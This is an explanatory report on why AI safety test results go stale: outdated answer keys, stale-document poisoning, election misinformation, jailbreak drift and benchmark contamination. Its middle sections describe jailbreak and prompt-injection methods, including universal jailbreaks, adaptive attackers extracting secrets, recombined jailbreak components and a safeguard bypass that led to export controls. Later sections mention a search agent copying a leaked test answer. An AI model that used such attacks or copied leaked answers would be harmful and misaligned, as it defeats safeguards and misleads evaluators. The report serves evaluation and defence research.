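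### Evidence on current models

Most of the models in these studies are now old. Even Chance and Chang, writing in November 2026, tested GPT-4o and small open models from 2024. Bokaei, Magdy and Webber (2026) tested a newer model, GPT-5, in *ParsHate*. They collected 10,000 Persian tweets, 1,000 for each year from 2013 to 2022, and had three native speakers label each one. Without training on the dataset, GPT-5 had an F1 of 0.60 on tweets from 2013, 0.51 on those from 2015 and 0.91 on those from 2022.

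GPT-5 may have been trained on more Persian from recent years than from earlier ones, but the mix of tweets also changed. Judging by the published figures, hateful tweets rose from about 18% of the sample in the first year to about 48% in the peak year, which makes a high F1 easier to reach. Bokaei and colleagues also trained Meta's Llama 3 on tweets from all ten years. It scored only 0.64 on tweets from 2013 compared with 0.90 on those from 2022, so a lack of training data from the early years can't fully explain the gap.

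Coded hate, which made up 7% of the hateful tweets, was much harder to detect than explicit hate. The Llama 3 model had an F1 of 0.84 on explicit hate and less than 0.1 on coded hate. One tweet it missed asked clerics what colour of rope they preferred. None of the words is an insult, and a reader has to know that offering a rope is a call for hanging. GPT-5 missed fewer such tweets but more often mistook harmless figures of speech for hate. *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (2026) describes a similar trade-off in Chinese customer reviews, where Gemini 2.5 Flash found the most coded expressions but raised more false alarms.

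GPT-5 did best on the tweets from 2022, but those were about three years old when OpenAI released it, so its results don't show how it handles insults coined after its training data ends. Testing that would require newer posts, labelled by people who know how the words are used now. The testers would also need to report false negatives and false positives separately, so that readers don't mistake a change in the share of hateful posts for a change in language.

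## How do news and changing facts make a test's answers wrong?

A court ruling, a new medical guideline or a changed registration deadline can turn a correct answer into a wrong one, and a chatbot that repeats the old answer may mislead someone who acts on it. Such changes can make a test result lose validity in three ways. The answer key may still contain the old fact, so the test marks correct answers as errors. The model may have learned the old fact in training and still repeat it. Or the model may search the web and find an outdated page.

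As with old hate speech labels, an outdated key can also hide an outdated model, because the two agree.

### Outdated answer keys

Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, checked the answer keys of five popular benchmarks of factual accuracy, published between 2017 and 2023. They used a language model to pick out the time-sensitive questions, whose factual answers can change. They looked up the current answers with an automated search on July 18 and 19, 2025, and put the same questions to eight models released in 2023 and 2024.

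They define three measures, calculated only over the time-sensitive questions. Let k be the answer in the key, c the current answer and m the model's answer.

- **Dataset Drift Score (DDS)** is the share of questions where k ≠ c, so the key is outdated.
- **Evaluation Misleading Rate (EMR)** is the share where m = c but m ≠ k, so the test marks a currently correct answer as wrong.
- **Temporal Alignment Gap (TAG)** is the share where m = c minus the share where m = k. It is positive if the model agrees with current facts more often than with the key.

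One of the benchmarks, SelfAware, asks which country has the most people. Its key gives China, but the answer is now India. Suppose this is one of ten time-sensitive questions on a test, the other nine keys are current, and two models answer those nine correctly. A model that answers "India" scores 90% and one that answers "China" scores 100%, so the test ranks them in the wrong order. The DDS is 10%. The first model has an EMR of 10% and a TAG of +10 points, and the second has an EMR of 0% and a TAG of −10 points.

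The table gives the published results, with GPT-4o-mini as the example because it usually had the highest EMR. The last column multiplies its EMR by the share of time-sensitive questions to get the percentage points it lost on the whole benchmark.

| Benchmark | Time-sensitive questions | DDS | EMR, GPT-4o-mini | Points lost overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (2017) | 2% | 37% | 20% | 0.4 |
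| BoolQ (2019) | 14% | 64% | 17% | 2.4 |
| Natural Questions (2019) | 10% | 24% | 24% | 2.5 |
| TruthfulQA (2022) | 20% | 37% | 23% | 4.5 |
| SelfAware (2023) | 11% | 28% | 22% | 2.5 |

According to the paper, between 24% and 64% of the time-sensitive questions had an outdated key, but both ends of that range look like errors. BoolQ's questions have yes-or-no answers, so whenever the key and the current answer differ, a model's answer should match exactly one of them. The published scores imply that each of the eight models' answers matched exactly one on 26% to 30% of questions, which suggests a DDS of about 30%. For Natural Questions, GPT-4o-mini's scores imply a DDS of at least 35%. The two doubtful figures are identical, to two decimal places, to another model's accuracy on the same two benchmarks, so someone may have copied them from the wrong table.

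The automated search is sometimes wrong, which can make a correct answer key look outdated. When people checked 105 of its answers, about 90% were right. GPT-4o-mini also helped extract the current answers from the pages found, which may have favoured its own answers.

Outdated answer keys can change which model looks better. On BoolQ's time-sensitive questions, Llama-3.1-8B matched the key 70% of the time and Qwen2.5-14B 59%. Against current facts, Qwen was right 64% of the time and Llama 58%. The effect on a whole benchmark is smaller, because most questions don't concern changing facts and because models also gain points for outdated answers that match the key. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, these gains reduce GPT-4o-mini's loss from 4.5 points to about 3. A tester can correct this error by updating the key and regrading the stored answers.

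### Outdated knowledge in the model

Updating the answer key also shows where the model's knowledge is out of date. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) collects cases in which official advice or rules had reversed. For example, doctors used to prescribe beta-blockers routinely after a heart attack even when the heart still pumped normally, and vitamin D with calcium to prevent fractures. Authorities later withdrew or narrowed these recommendations.

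The researchers tested 12 models on 33 medical reversals that were already years old when the models came out, and on 87 that happened close to or after their training. GPT-4o answered all of the older ones correctly but only 76% of the recent ones. Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 100% to 87%, and the small Qwen2.5-7B from 97% to 61%. All 12 models did worse on the recent reversals, and for 10 the gap was statistically significant. The two sets don't overlap, so the recent questions may also have been harder.

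Developers try to make up for a frozen model's outdated knowledge by letting it search the web, but then outdated pages can mislead it.

### Outdated pages

Ahmed and colleagues mainly studied whether an outdated document can make a model abandon a correct answer. Their benchmark has 317 reversals: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in the policies of online platforms. One legal item could be the US Supreme Court's 2024 decision to end the Chevron doctrine, under which courts had deferred to federal agencies for four decades.

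Each question has a current answer, a superseded answer and a short document supporting each, written from a dated official source. The researchers first asked the question without a document and kept only the items that the model answered correctly. They then asked again with the outdated document in the prompt. The poisoning rate is the share of these items on which the model no longer gave the current answer:

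poisoning rate = (items right without the document but not right with it) / (items right without the document)

The table gives the rates when the prompt also told the model that "if it conflicts with prior knowledge, follow the dated documentation".

| Model | Medicine | Law | Software | Platform policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76% | 62% | 35% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 85% | 61% | 25% | 41% |
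| Llama-3.1-8B | 66% | 20% | 29% | 42% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 91% | 35% | 17% | 41% |

These rates partly reflect instruction following, because the prompt told the model to prefer the document and its heading called the document the "most current" one found. The version with a neutral heading and no instruction is a fairer guide to ordinary search. In that version, Qwen2.5-7B gave wrong answers on 29% to 44% of items, depending on the field, and Llama-3.1-8B on 15% to 30%. These are still large shares of questions that the models could answer without help.

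As a control, the researchers gave six models the up-to-date document for each of the 87 medical items. No correct answer became wrong, and every model gave the current answer on at least 86 items. The models could use a document, so confusion about the format didn't cause the poisoning. But the control covered only medicine and used the prompt with the instruction to follow the document, so it can't show how well the models choose between their own knowledge and a document.

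A further experiment tested that choice more directly by keeping the old document the same for 50 reversals and changing only the date on which the model was supposedly answering. This had little effect on the two largest models, which made a net switch to the current answer on only 6 or 7 of the 50 items. When the prompt included the date the old advice had stopped applying, they switched on 47 to 50. Web pages rarely include that date, though they often include a publication date.

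Better general knowledge offers limited protection against outdated documents. GPT-5.5 answered at least 92% of the questions correctly on its own, but an outdated document overturned 74 of its 83 correct medical answers. In the other fields, only 11% to 26% of correct answers were overturned, though the samples were small. Ranking newer documents higher reduced poisoning by 5 to 10 percentage points for two other models, but only if the dates were accurate. With wrong dates, the ranking never selected the up-to-date document.

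For a safety evaluation, this means that a good score without search doesn't carry over to a product with search. A good score with search can also expire without any change to the model or the page. If a guideline changes and the old page stays online, the search returns the same text as on the day of the test, but the text is now wrong. (A search tool can also find a test's own published answers, which inflates the score instead.)

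### Voting information before the 2026 midterms

States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) explains that US election rules vary between states and counties and change with each election, so an answer for the wrong year can make a voter miss a deadline. PBS reported that in a 2024 test, four out of five chatbots wrongly said that Nevada voters could not register in the last weeks before Election Day, although the state had allowed same-day registration since 2019.

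The largest test before the November 2026 midterms covered ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two AI features of Google Search. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned it, and the firm Dewey Digital asked questions copied word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that 13.9% of the October answers about voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate. In 5.9% of answers, the error could mislead a voter, for instance about the day of the election. Claude was wrong or outdated in about one answer in three, Copilot in one in four and ChatGPT in one in ten.

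Anthropic disputed the method, saying that part of the test had used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive, according to the NPR story *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026). IFPG responded that it had found comparable results on the web interface. The objection concerns the difference between a model and a deployed system, and IFPG's answer is reasonable if the comparison was large enough. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers, in which case October's figure for Copilot may already be out of date.

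The 13.9% combines outdated answers with other errors, but a smaller test from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, counts them separately. For *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) asked six models 15 voter questions for each of ten states in June 2026, with web search switched on. Of the English answers, 6% were outdated, 6% were wrong for other reasons and 16% were incomplete or unclear. DeepSeek's model gave outdated answers 20% of the time and often treated the coming election as if it were in 2025.

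In Arizona, such an error could cause someone to lose their vote. If officials can't match the signature on a mail ballot, the voter has a few days after the election to confirm it. The limit used to be five business days, but a temporary law made it five calendar days for elections from 2024 to 2026. Five of the six models gave the old limit. With Election Day on November 3, a voter who trusted them would have expected a deadline of November 10, but the actual deadline was November 8. Because the law is temporary, an answer key written for 2026 may also be wrong for the next election.

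The errors may have had different causes in Arizona and Ohio. In Arizona, even the best model was fully accurate on only 70% of questions, and de la Fuente and colleagues suspect that all the models had trouble finding current information. In Ohio, accuracy ranged from 30% to 83%, which suggests that differences between the models mattered more. Searching helped overall, since only a third of answers that cited no source were complete.

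They chose states with recent or pending changes, so their rates are probably higher than the national average. They also asked each question only once and used developer interfaces for five of the six models, so their results are open to Anthropic's objection too. Other tests produced quite different rates. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports a study in which nearly 36% of answers about elections contained a factual error. None of these tests show how many people missed a deadline or lost a vote because of a wrong answer.

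### Repeated audits of news claims

Repeated audits might show whether a model's answers get worse as the news changes, if they kept the model the same, but a single test can't. The best-known repeated audit comes from NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources and tests whether chatbots repeat false claims. Ten leading chatbots repeated false claims 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026).

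The rise is weak evidence about frozen models because the questions and the products both changed between the two audits, and either change could account for the higher rate. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* explains that each audit uses claims spreading in that month, and that companies regularly adjust their models and safeguards.

IFPG's test has the same limitation, even though it collected answers over several months. Gardner reports that the chatbots cited social media far less in October than before, a sign that the products, their search results or both had changed during the test. Fortune (2025) describes an MIT study of 16 million answers about the 2024 US election, which found that the traits models associated with the candidates shifted over the campaign. After Kamala Harris replaced Joe Biden as the Democratic candidate, Biden's scores fell for almost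 every adjective except "incompetent". The researchers caution that news events did not necessarily cause these shifts.

Updates can also make answers better. States United found that accuracy was improving, though ChatGPT and Google's AI still gave incomplete and inconsistent answers. Judging chatbots fairly also requires comparing them with what people would otherwise use. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) found that chatbots debunked false stories about three-quarters of the time. One expert said a teacher would be delighted if students using an ordinary search engine did as well.

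None of these audits shows what happens to a frozen model, because none is known to have kept its model fixed. *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* (Metaxa and Engler, 2026) calls for continuous monitoring, but monitoring live products would leave the same gap. A tester could fill it by asking one model snapshot the same questions every month and grading the answers against that month's facts. Running the test without search would show how quickly the model's own knowledge goes out of date, and repeating it with search would show how much of the lost accuracy current web pages can restore.

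## How fast do new attacks and tools overtake a result?

The changes described so far mostly happen for reasons unrelated to the model. For example, voters ask about a new deadline because the law has changed. But people who want harmful help look for prompts that make the model fail. Once they find one, they can reuse and share it, so a test result about misuse can go out of date within days. A finding that a model can't do something dangerous can also go out of date, because better tools and more computation let the same weights do more.

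### Pass rates on known attacks

A jailbreak is a prompt meant to get a model to help with something its developer trained it to refuse. Suppose a tester tries 1,000 jailbreaks on a model and it resists 999 of them, a pass rate of 99.9%. Attackers have no reason to keep sending the 999 that fail. If someone posts the one that works on a forum, most attacks the following week may use it, and nearly all of those could succeed even though the model hasn't changed.

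OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company checks that Astra resists jailbreaks found in earlier testing periods and runs new rounds of automated attacks.

Checking old jailbreaks is worthwhile because attackers reuse them. In tests by the bug-bounty firm 0DIN, 130 known jailbreaks worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Claude Fable 5 (Hall, 2026, *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*). But a developer can block known jailbreaks one by one without making new ones harder to find.

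Safeguards can do much worse on attacks they were not built for. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) reports a test of LlamaGuard-8B, a model that screens prompts before they reach a chatbot. It blocked 72% of 100 plainly worded harmful requests. When the researchers rewrote the same requests using three attack methods that were not in its training, it blocked 50%, 20% and 12%. The attacks are undated, so the experiment can't show how quickly a safeguard falls behind.

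### The JailbreaksOverTime dataset

*JAILBREAKSOVERTIME* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) introduced a dated dataset to measure this, with 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts from February to December 2023. The paper studied universal jailbreaks, which are reusable texts that an attacker can combine with many different harmful requests.

The harmless prompts came from WildChat, which LENS also used. About 900 of the jailbreaks came from JailbreakHub, a collection of posts from forums such as Reddit and Discord, which the researchers cleaned and relabelled. The other 3,000 came from JailbreakChat, a website where people posted jailbreaks and voted on them. The site is no longer maintained, but the Internet Archive had kept 188 snapshots with vote counts.

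Votes don't show how often people used a jailbreak, so Piet and colleagues simulated its use. They drew ten jailbreaks for each day, and the probability of drawing jailbreak i was

φ_i / (φ_1 + … + φ_m),

where m is the number of jailbreaks on the site that day. Half the time, on average, the draw imitated a novice who picks whatever is popular, and φ_i was the jailbreak's net votes. Otherwise it imitated an experienced user who follows trends, and φ_i was the rate at which the jailbreak was gaining votes. Negative values counted as zero. The researchers then added a different harmful request to each jailbreak, so that a detector couldn't succeed by memorising the requests.

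They trained a small language model on the first month of data to tell jailbreaks from harmless prompts, then tested it on the following nine months without retraining it. Such a detector scores each prompt and flags those above a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lets more attacks through, so a miss rate is only meaningful together with a false positive rate. If users send a million harmless prompts a day, a false positive rate of 0.1% means 1,000 false alarms a day, and 1% means 10,000.

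At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the share of attacks the detector missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% within nine months. At a false positive rate of 1%, it missed 2.5% of attacks in the last month. Piet and colleagues call the cause concept drift, but in the terms used here it is covariate shift, because they assume the correct label for each prompt stays the same.

The size of the increase is uncertain. The dataset averages about 390 jailbreaks a month, so 5.5% is roughly 20 prompts. The 3,000 jailbreaks from the website use only 76 different texts, and one or two newly popular texts could account for most of the misses. Piet and colleagues measured the last month only once. When they repeated the main experiment ten times, the average miss rate over the whole period was 4.2%, with a margin of error of 2 percentage points.

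### Retraining and monitoring the detector

Having people label new prompts every week to retrain the detector is expensive, so Piet and colleagues tried self-training. People labelled only the first month of prompts. Each week after that, the current detector labelled the new prompts. The researchers added these to the training data as if every label were correct, then trained a new detector to use the following week.

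They also built a second method, active monitoring, which recognises attacks by their effect:

1. A filter picks out prompts that received a harmful answer.
2. A language model separates the harmful request from the rest of the prompt, which may be a jailbreak.
3. The system combines the rest of the prompt with ten other harmful requests, each about a different type of harm, and sends them to a test model.
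4. If the answers contain at least five types of harm, the system labels the prompt a jailbreak.

The table gives the share of attacks that each method missed over the whole period.

| Method | Missed at 0.1% false positives | Missed at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Detector trained once, on the first month | 4.2% | 2.0% |
| Retrained weekly on its own labels | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Retrained weekly on human labels | 0.3% | 0.2% |
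| Active monitoring | Not reported | 4.1% of attacks that got a harmful answer, 18.5% of all attacks |

Self-training worked as well as human labelling because the jailbreaks changed slowly. Each week's detector could still recognise most of the new ones, so its labels were nearly all correct. But self-training did worse than no retraining when the researchers started from one week of human labels instead of a month. At a false positive rate of 1%, a detector that they never retrained missed 2.0% of attacks, compared with 2.5% for weekly self-training and 3.3% for monthly self-training. The self-trained detector was probably learning from its own mistakes, since retraining on human labels, weekly or monthly, kept misses at 0.2%.

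Self-training also did little against sudden changes. The researchers tried two kinds of machine-generated attack that were not in the dataset. Among the attacks that got a harmful answer, the self-trained detector caught 10% of one kind and 14% of the other, while active monitoring caught 51% and 79%. Active monitoring was less accurate on familiar attacks, but its performance stayed constant over the ten months. A developer could use it to find new types of jailbreak, then add examples of them to the detector's training data. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) proposes a further safeguard that signals when incoming attacks have changed enough that a detector may need recalibrating.

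These results are about a detector, not the chatbot it protects. An attack that the detector misses may still fail. The test model gave no harmful answer to 43% of the attacks that the self-trained detector missed. The increase in misses therefore doesn't translate directly into an increase in harm.

Real attackers might also be harder to keep up with than the simulated ones. Piet and colleagues assume that attackers don't know about the detector or don't try to evade it, and they leave out attacks spread over several messages. They also date each website jailbreak from the day its net votes peaked, so the data omit its earliest uses. Someone who probed the detector would probably find a gap in much less than nine months.

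### Testers who adapt

Adaptive testers watch how a defence responds and revise their attacks, a step that Piet and colleagues left out. Several recent studies used this approach to test defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that defences with low failure rates on 420 fixed cases failed up to 50% of the time against adaptive attacks. But the researchers ran the adaptive attacks on only 40 cases, chosen because they were vulnerable, so the difference overstates the effect of adapting.

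Automated search can miss attacks that people find. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) compared automated search with human testers on a selected set of scenarios and defences. Automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human testers collectively succeeded every time. The paper also found that defences with near-zero failure rates on public benchmarks were often among the easiest to break with new attacks.

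Persistent attackers can also break defences that hold at first. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defence setups with an automated attacker that revised its approach over hundreds of rounds and made more than 20,000 attempts to extract secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with their default safety settings, revealed all their secrets within ten rounds, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 took longer. A filter outside the model, which checked each answer before the user saw it, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. The filter probably had an easier task than most safeguards, because a developer can know the secrets in advance but can't list every harmful answer.

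Another way to assess a safeguard is to measure how long experts need to break it. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, does this for leading models. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, says that its testers had found universal jailbreaks for every system they had tested. They needed 10 minutes to break one model's safeguards against biological misuse, and over 7 hours to break those of another model released six months later. The first attack used a publicly known weakness, while the second required a new jailbreak. AISI credits the progress to extra layers of safeguards.

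The time an expert needs to break a model is a better guide to the next attack than a pass rate, but it varies widely by subject. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, describes a model that took about 5 hours to break on biological misuse and about 10 minutes on other harmful requests. A developer that reports only the 5-hour figure may be describing its best-defended subject.

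More recent models have taken a similar amount of time to jailbreak. In spring 2026, AISI's experts needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, according to *GPT-5.5 Matches Claude Mythos On 32-Step Cyberattack, UK AISI Reports*. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request in the test. A configuration problem then kept AISI from verifying OpenAI's fix. The security firm Penligent, citing OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, reports that AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of pre-launch testing, some within hours. OpenAI blocked the specific attacks, but AISI expected further testing to uncover similar ones.

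GPT-5.6 nevertheless did well in a test that FAR.AI described in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026). Researchers broke known jailbreaks into components and used a program to recombine them into many attacks. They then estimated how much an attacker would have to spend with this program to find a universal jailbreak, defined as one that succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject area. They estimated $58 for Grok 4.5. They found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Fable 5 and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

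This is consistent with AISI's result. OpenAI had blocked the attacks that AISI reported, and FAR.AI's program recombined known techniques, while experts can invent new ones. FAR.AI says that a pass doesn't certify a model as secure, and that jailbreaking expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold for some models.

### Three days in June 2026

Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on June 9, 2026, shows how quickly a new attack can change people's view of a tested model. According to Expert Insights' *Anthropic Releases Frontier Mythos Model*, an external bug bounty had found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours of testing, although AISI had made early progress towards one. The article also quotes a security researcher's warning that claims of jailbreak resistance describe only a single moment.

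By June 12, the US government had learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed the safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. The government imposed export controls, and Anthropic suspended access for all users because it couldn't check their nationality. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company then trained a new classifier, a separate system that blocks risky requests. The classifier stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags more harmless coding requests. Access returned on July 1.

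Anthropic considers the bypass minor. Weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and as of June 30 nobody had discovered a universal jailbreak. If nobody had found one, the bug bounty's result still held, but it had not ruled out a narrower bypass that the government considered serious enough to restrict the model. The 99% figure covers one known technique, so it has the same limitation as other pass rates.

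The seriousness of a jailbreak can also change over time. Anthropic later published a draft severity scale that rates a jailbreak partly by how far it takes an attacker beyond the tools available at the time. In one hypothetical example, a jailbreak lets a model find Log4Shell, a real software flaw that became public in December 2021. The scale rates this jailbreak as serious at that time, assuming no other tool could find the flaw, but it would get the lowest rating today because every scanner detects Log4Shell. The model behaves the same way in both cases, and only the standard for judging it (h) has changed.

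### Better tools, prompts and larger budgets

Some safety tests measure what a model can do, such as whether it can carry out a cyberattack, and a developer may use a low score to justify lighter safeguards. But a low score means only that the testers couldn't get the model to do the task with the tools, prompts and computation they used. Shevlane and colleagues note that GPT-3 had been available for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason step by step could greatly improve its performance. They add that a model might later use newer models as tools, which the original test couldn't have included.

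AISI has measured the effect of better tools. Its staff spent two weeks improving the scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and instructions and manages its work. With the new scaffold, the same model's success rate on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points. In a related comparison, AISI's best scaffold reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens that an unoptimised one needed. (Tokens are the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and their number is a common measure of how much computation it uses.)

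Larger token budgets have an even greater effect. AISI allowed 2.5 million tokens per attempt for the scaffold comparison in its December 2025 report. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from March 2026, allowed up to 50 million, and models solved about 8% of the tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to that limit.

A few months later, AISI's *More compute, more capability* reported what this means for individual models. It used the 80% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model has an 80% chance of completing. With the same weights, one recent model's horizon on cyber tasks rose from about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens to about 4 hours with 50 million. For the most capable models, AISI estimates that the horizon rises from roughly 2 hours to 14.

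In the March experiments, success rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget:

S(B) ≈ a + b × log₂(B)

Here S is the success rate, B is the number of tokens, and b is the gain in S from each doubling of B. AISI suggests that a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, possibly enough to cross a risk threshold. That increase in tokens is about 4.6 doublings, each adding about 5.4 percentage points. The formula can hold only over a limited range, since the success rate can't exceed 100%.

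An attacker wouldn't need much money to use such a budget. AISI's runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60, although a difficult task may take many attempts. The model could have used this budget on release day, so part of the problem is that the original test was too small. But as tokens get cheaper and people build better scaffolds, more attackers can reach this higher performance. Some legal rules therefore treat new tools or extra computation as possible reasons to reassess a model.

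More computation appears to help most where a model can check its own work, for example by running code. But on HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI recommends reporting success rates across a range of budgets. If success is still rising when the test stops, the final score is a lower bound on what the model can do.

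## What happens to a test after it is published?

Publishing a safety test lets other people check it and run it on their own models. It also makes the prompts, and sometimes the answers, available to developers and models. Once they reach a model, the test is contaminated, and people often assume that every score on it is unreliable.

A frozen model that can't search the web can't have seen a test that came out after its training data ends. Suppose model A has no web search, its training data ends in December 2024, and it scores 70% on a test published in March 2025. Contamination can't have raised that score, however widely the test spreads afterwards. If model B, with training data up to December 2025, scores 80%, it may be better than A or it may have seen the test. And if someone reruns A with web search, A may find the answers. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and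 Innovation, points out that answers can leak this way even when the test is newer than the model.

The relevant dates aren't always clear. Test items can be older than the test. SWE-bench Verified, a programming test from August 2024, consists of real bugs that people had already fixed in public code. A developer's stated cutoff may also cover only part of the training data. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic gives May 2025 as the end date for public web text but no date for data from contractors and users.

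### How a published test reaches a model

The most direct way a published test loses validity is through training. A developer's crawler downloads a copy, the developer fails to filter it out, and the model memorises some of the items. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a search for this kind of memorisation. GPT-5 questioned three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each problem over 15 turns. For some problems, each model could reproduce the original fix or details of the problem's exact wording, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash could do so when given only a problem's ID.

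OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the test. It published examples of memorisation but no count of them, so the effect on scores is uncertain. It also found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that should have been almost impossible, about 6% of the test's 500. Memorisation may have helped with other problems too.

Removing the test itself from the training data isn't enough, because models can also learn from related pages. In one SWE-bench problem, a correct solution needed a setting that the description didn't mention. GPT-5.2 worked out that the setting belonged there because it knew the software's release notes.

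Developers can also train a model or adjust a filter to do well on a known test. They can write examples similar to the test items until the score improves, without copying any. One benchmark developer interviewed by Li and colleagues cited Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure becomes less useful once people aim for it.

Safety filters may show this effect. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten filters on 1,300 public prompts and 145 new ones. The filter with the best overall score, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, classified 91% of the public prompts correctly but only 34% of the new ones. Young suggests contamination may be responsible. But the purpose of the new prompts was more carefully disguised. Nearly all of the new prompts were also harmful, while about 500 of the public ones seem to have been harmless.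 A filter that let everything through would therefore have scored about 38% on the public prompts and 7% on the new ones.

The last way a published test can reach a model is through search during the test. Contaminated training data affects only models trained after the leak, but search can raise the score of a model whose weights haven't changed.

### What dates can reveal

Testers can look for contamination from training by comparing a model's scores on items from before and after its training cutoff. For example, a safety test might consist of dated harmful prompts, with the score being the share that the model refuses.

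| Model | Older prompts | Newer prompts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model, trained after the older prompts came out | 95% | 80% | 15 points |
| Earlier model, trained before any of them came out | 85% | 78% | 7 points |

The new model's 15-point drop could be due to contamination, or the newer prompts may be harder. The earlier model had seen neither group, so its 7-point drop is an estimate of the difference in difficulty. If harder prompts affect both models equally, contamination might explain the remaining 8 points. But with 100 prompts in each group, the margin of error is about 14 points, so the 8 points could be due to chance. The tester would need about 300 prompts in each group to reduce the margin to 8 points.

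Two tests from 2024 made such comparisons well known. LiveCodeBench collected programming contest problems with their release dates, so that testers could compare a model's scores on problems released before and after its cutoff. GSM1k used newly written maths problems designed to match those in the older GSM8K. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) cites GSM1k as evidence of contamination in many model families. *AntiLeakBench* (2024) later automated the approach by generating questions from facts that changed after a model's cutoff.

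The blog tianpan.co (2026) describes a similar study of TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. Researchers wrote new questions to match the originals and found that contamination had inflated scores by up to 16 percentage points across 20 models. Sixteen points is the largest gap, so the typical effect may be much smaller.

More recently, *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tested search agents on facts from the previous 90 days. According to the news site The Decoder, every model scored below 2% without search. With search, they scored about 25 to 40 points lower than on BrowseComp, an older test. People found the two tests about equally hard, so difficulty is unlikely to explain the gap. However, the models may have learned the older facts from ordinary web pages rather than from the test itself. Comparing scores on older and newer facts can show that training helped a model,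 but not whether the model had seen the test.

Some checks find little memorisation. *Benchmark Contamination*, a set of notes on the evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview, reports that all the models compared did slightly better on altered versions of chart questions than on the originals. Testers can also search training text for the test items, as Infini-gram mini's *Benchmark Contamination Monitoring System* does with open collections, but leading developers generally keep their own training data private.

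### Finding answers during the test

Han and colleagues at the data company Scale AI ran three of Perplexity's search agents on three tests of knowledge and reasoning. They checked whether the search results included a copy of the test on Hugging Face, a site where people share datasets. The agents found copies for about 3.4% of questions in Humanity's Last Exam, 1% in SimpleQA and 2% to 4% in GPQA. In one case, an agent abandoned its own answer and used the one it had found.

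The affected questions might have been easier than the rest, so the researchers ran them again with Hugging Face blocked. Accuracy on these questions fell by about 15%. Even if that means 15 percentage points, it would change the overall score on Humanity's Last Exam by about half a point, which matters only when models' scores are very close. But the researchers looked only for Hugging Face pages, so they probably missed leaks from other sites.

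A follow-up study, *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), examined the other pages that agents read. It used medical tests, whose questions often appear on exam preparation sites. Alibaba's Tongyi DeepResearch found both the question and its answer for about 24% of items in MedMCQA, a test based on Indian medical entrance exams. Google's Gemini Deep Research visited such pages for 60 of 100 questions from another test, MedQA.

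Frequent leaks don't necessarily raise scores much, because the model may already know the answers. Gemini scored 99% on those 100 questions with search and 97% without it. Wang and colleagues report that contamination inflated scores by up to 4%, but that may be too high. The figure seems to come from 149 questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Tongyi's agent correctly answered 24.8% of them and 20.8% of other questions, for which its search returned no suspicious links, but those other questions may have been harder. The agent found the actual answer to only three of the 149, so marking those three wrong would lower its score by 2 points.

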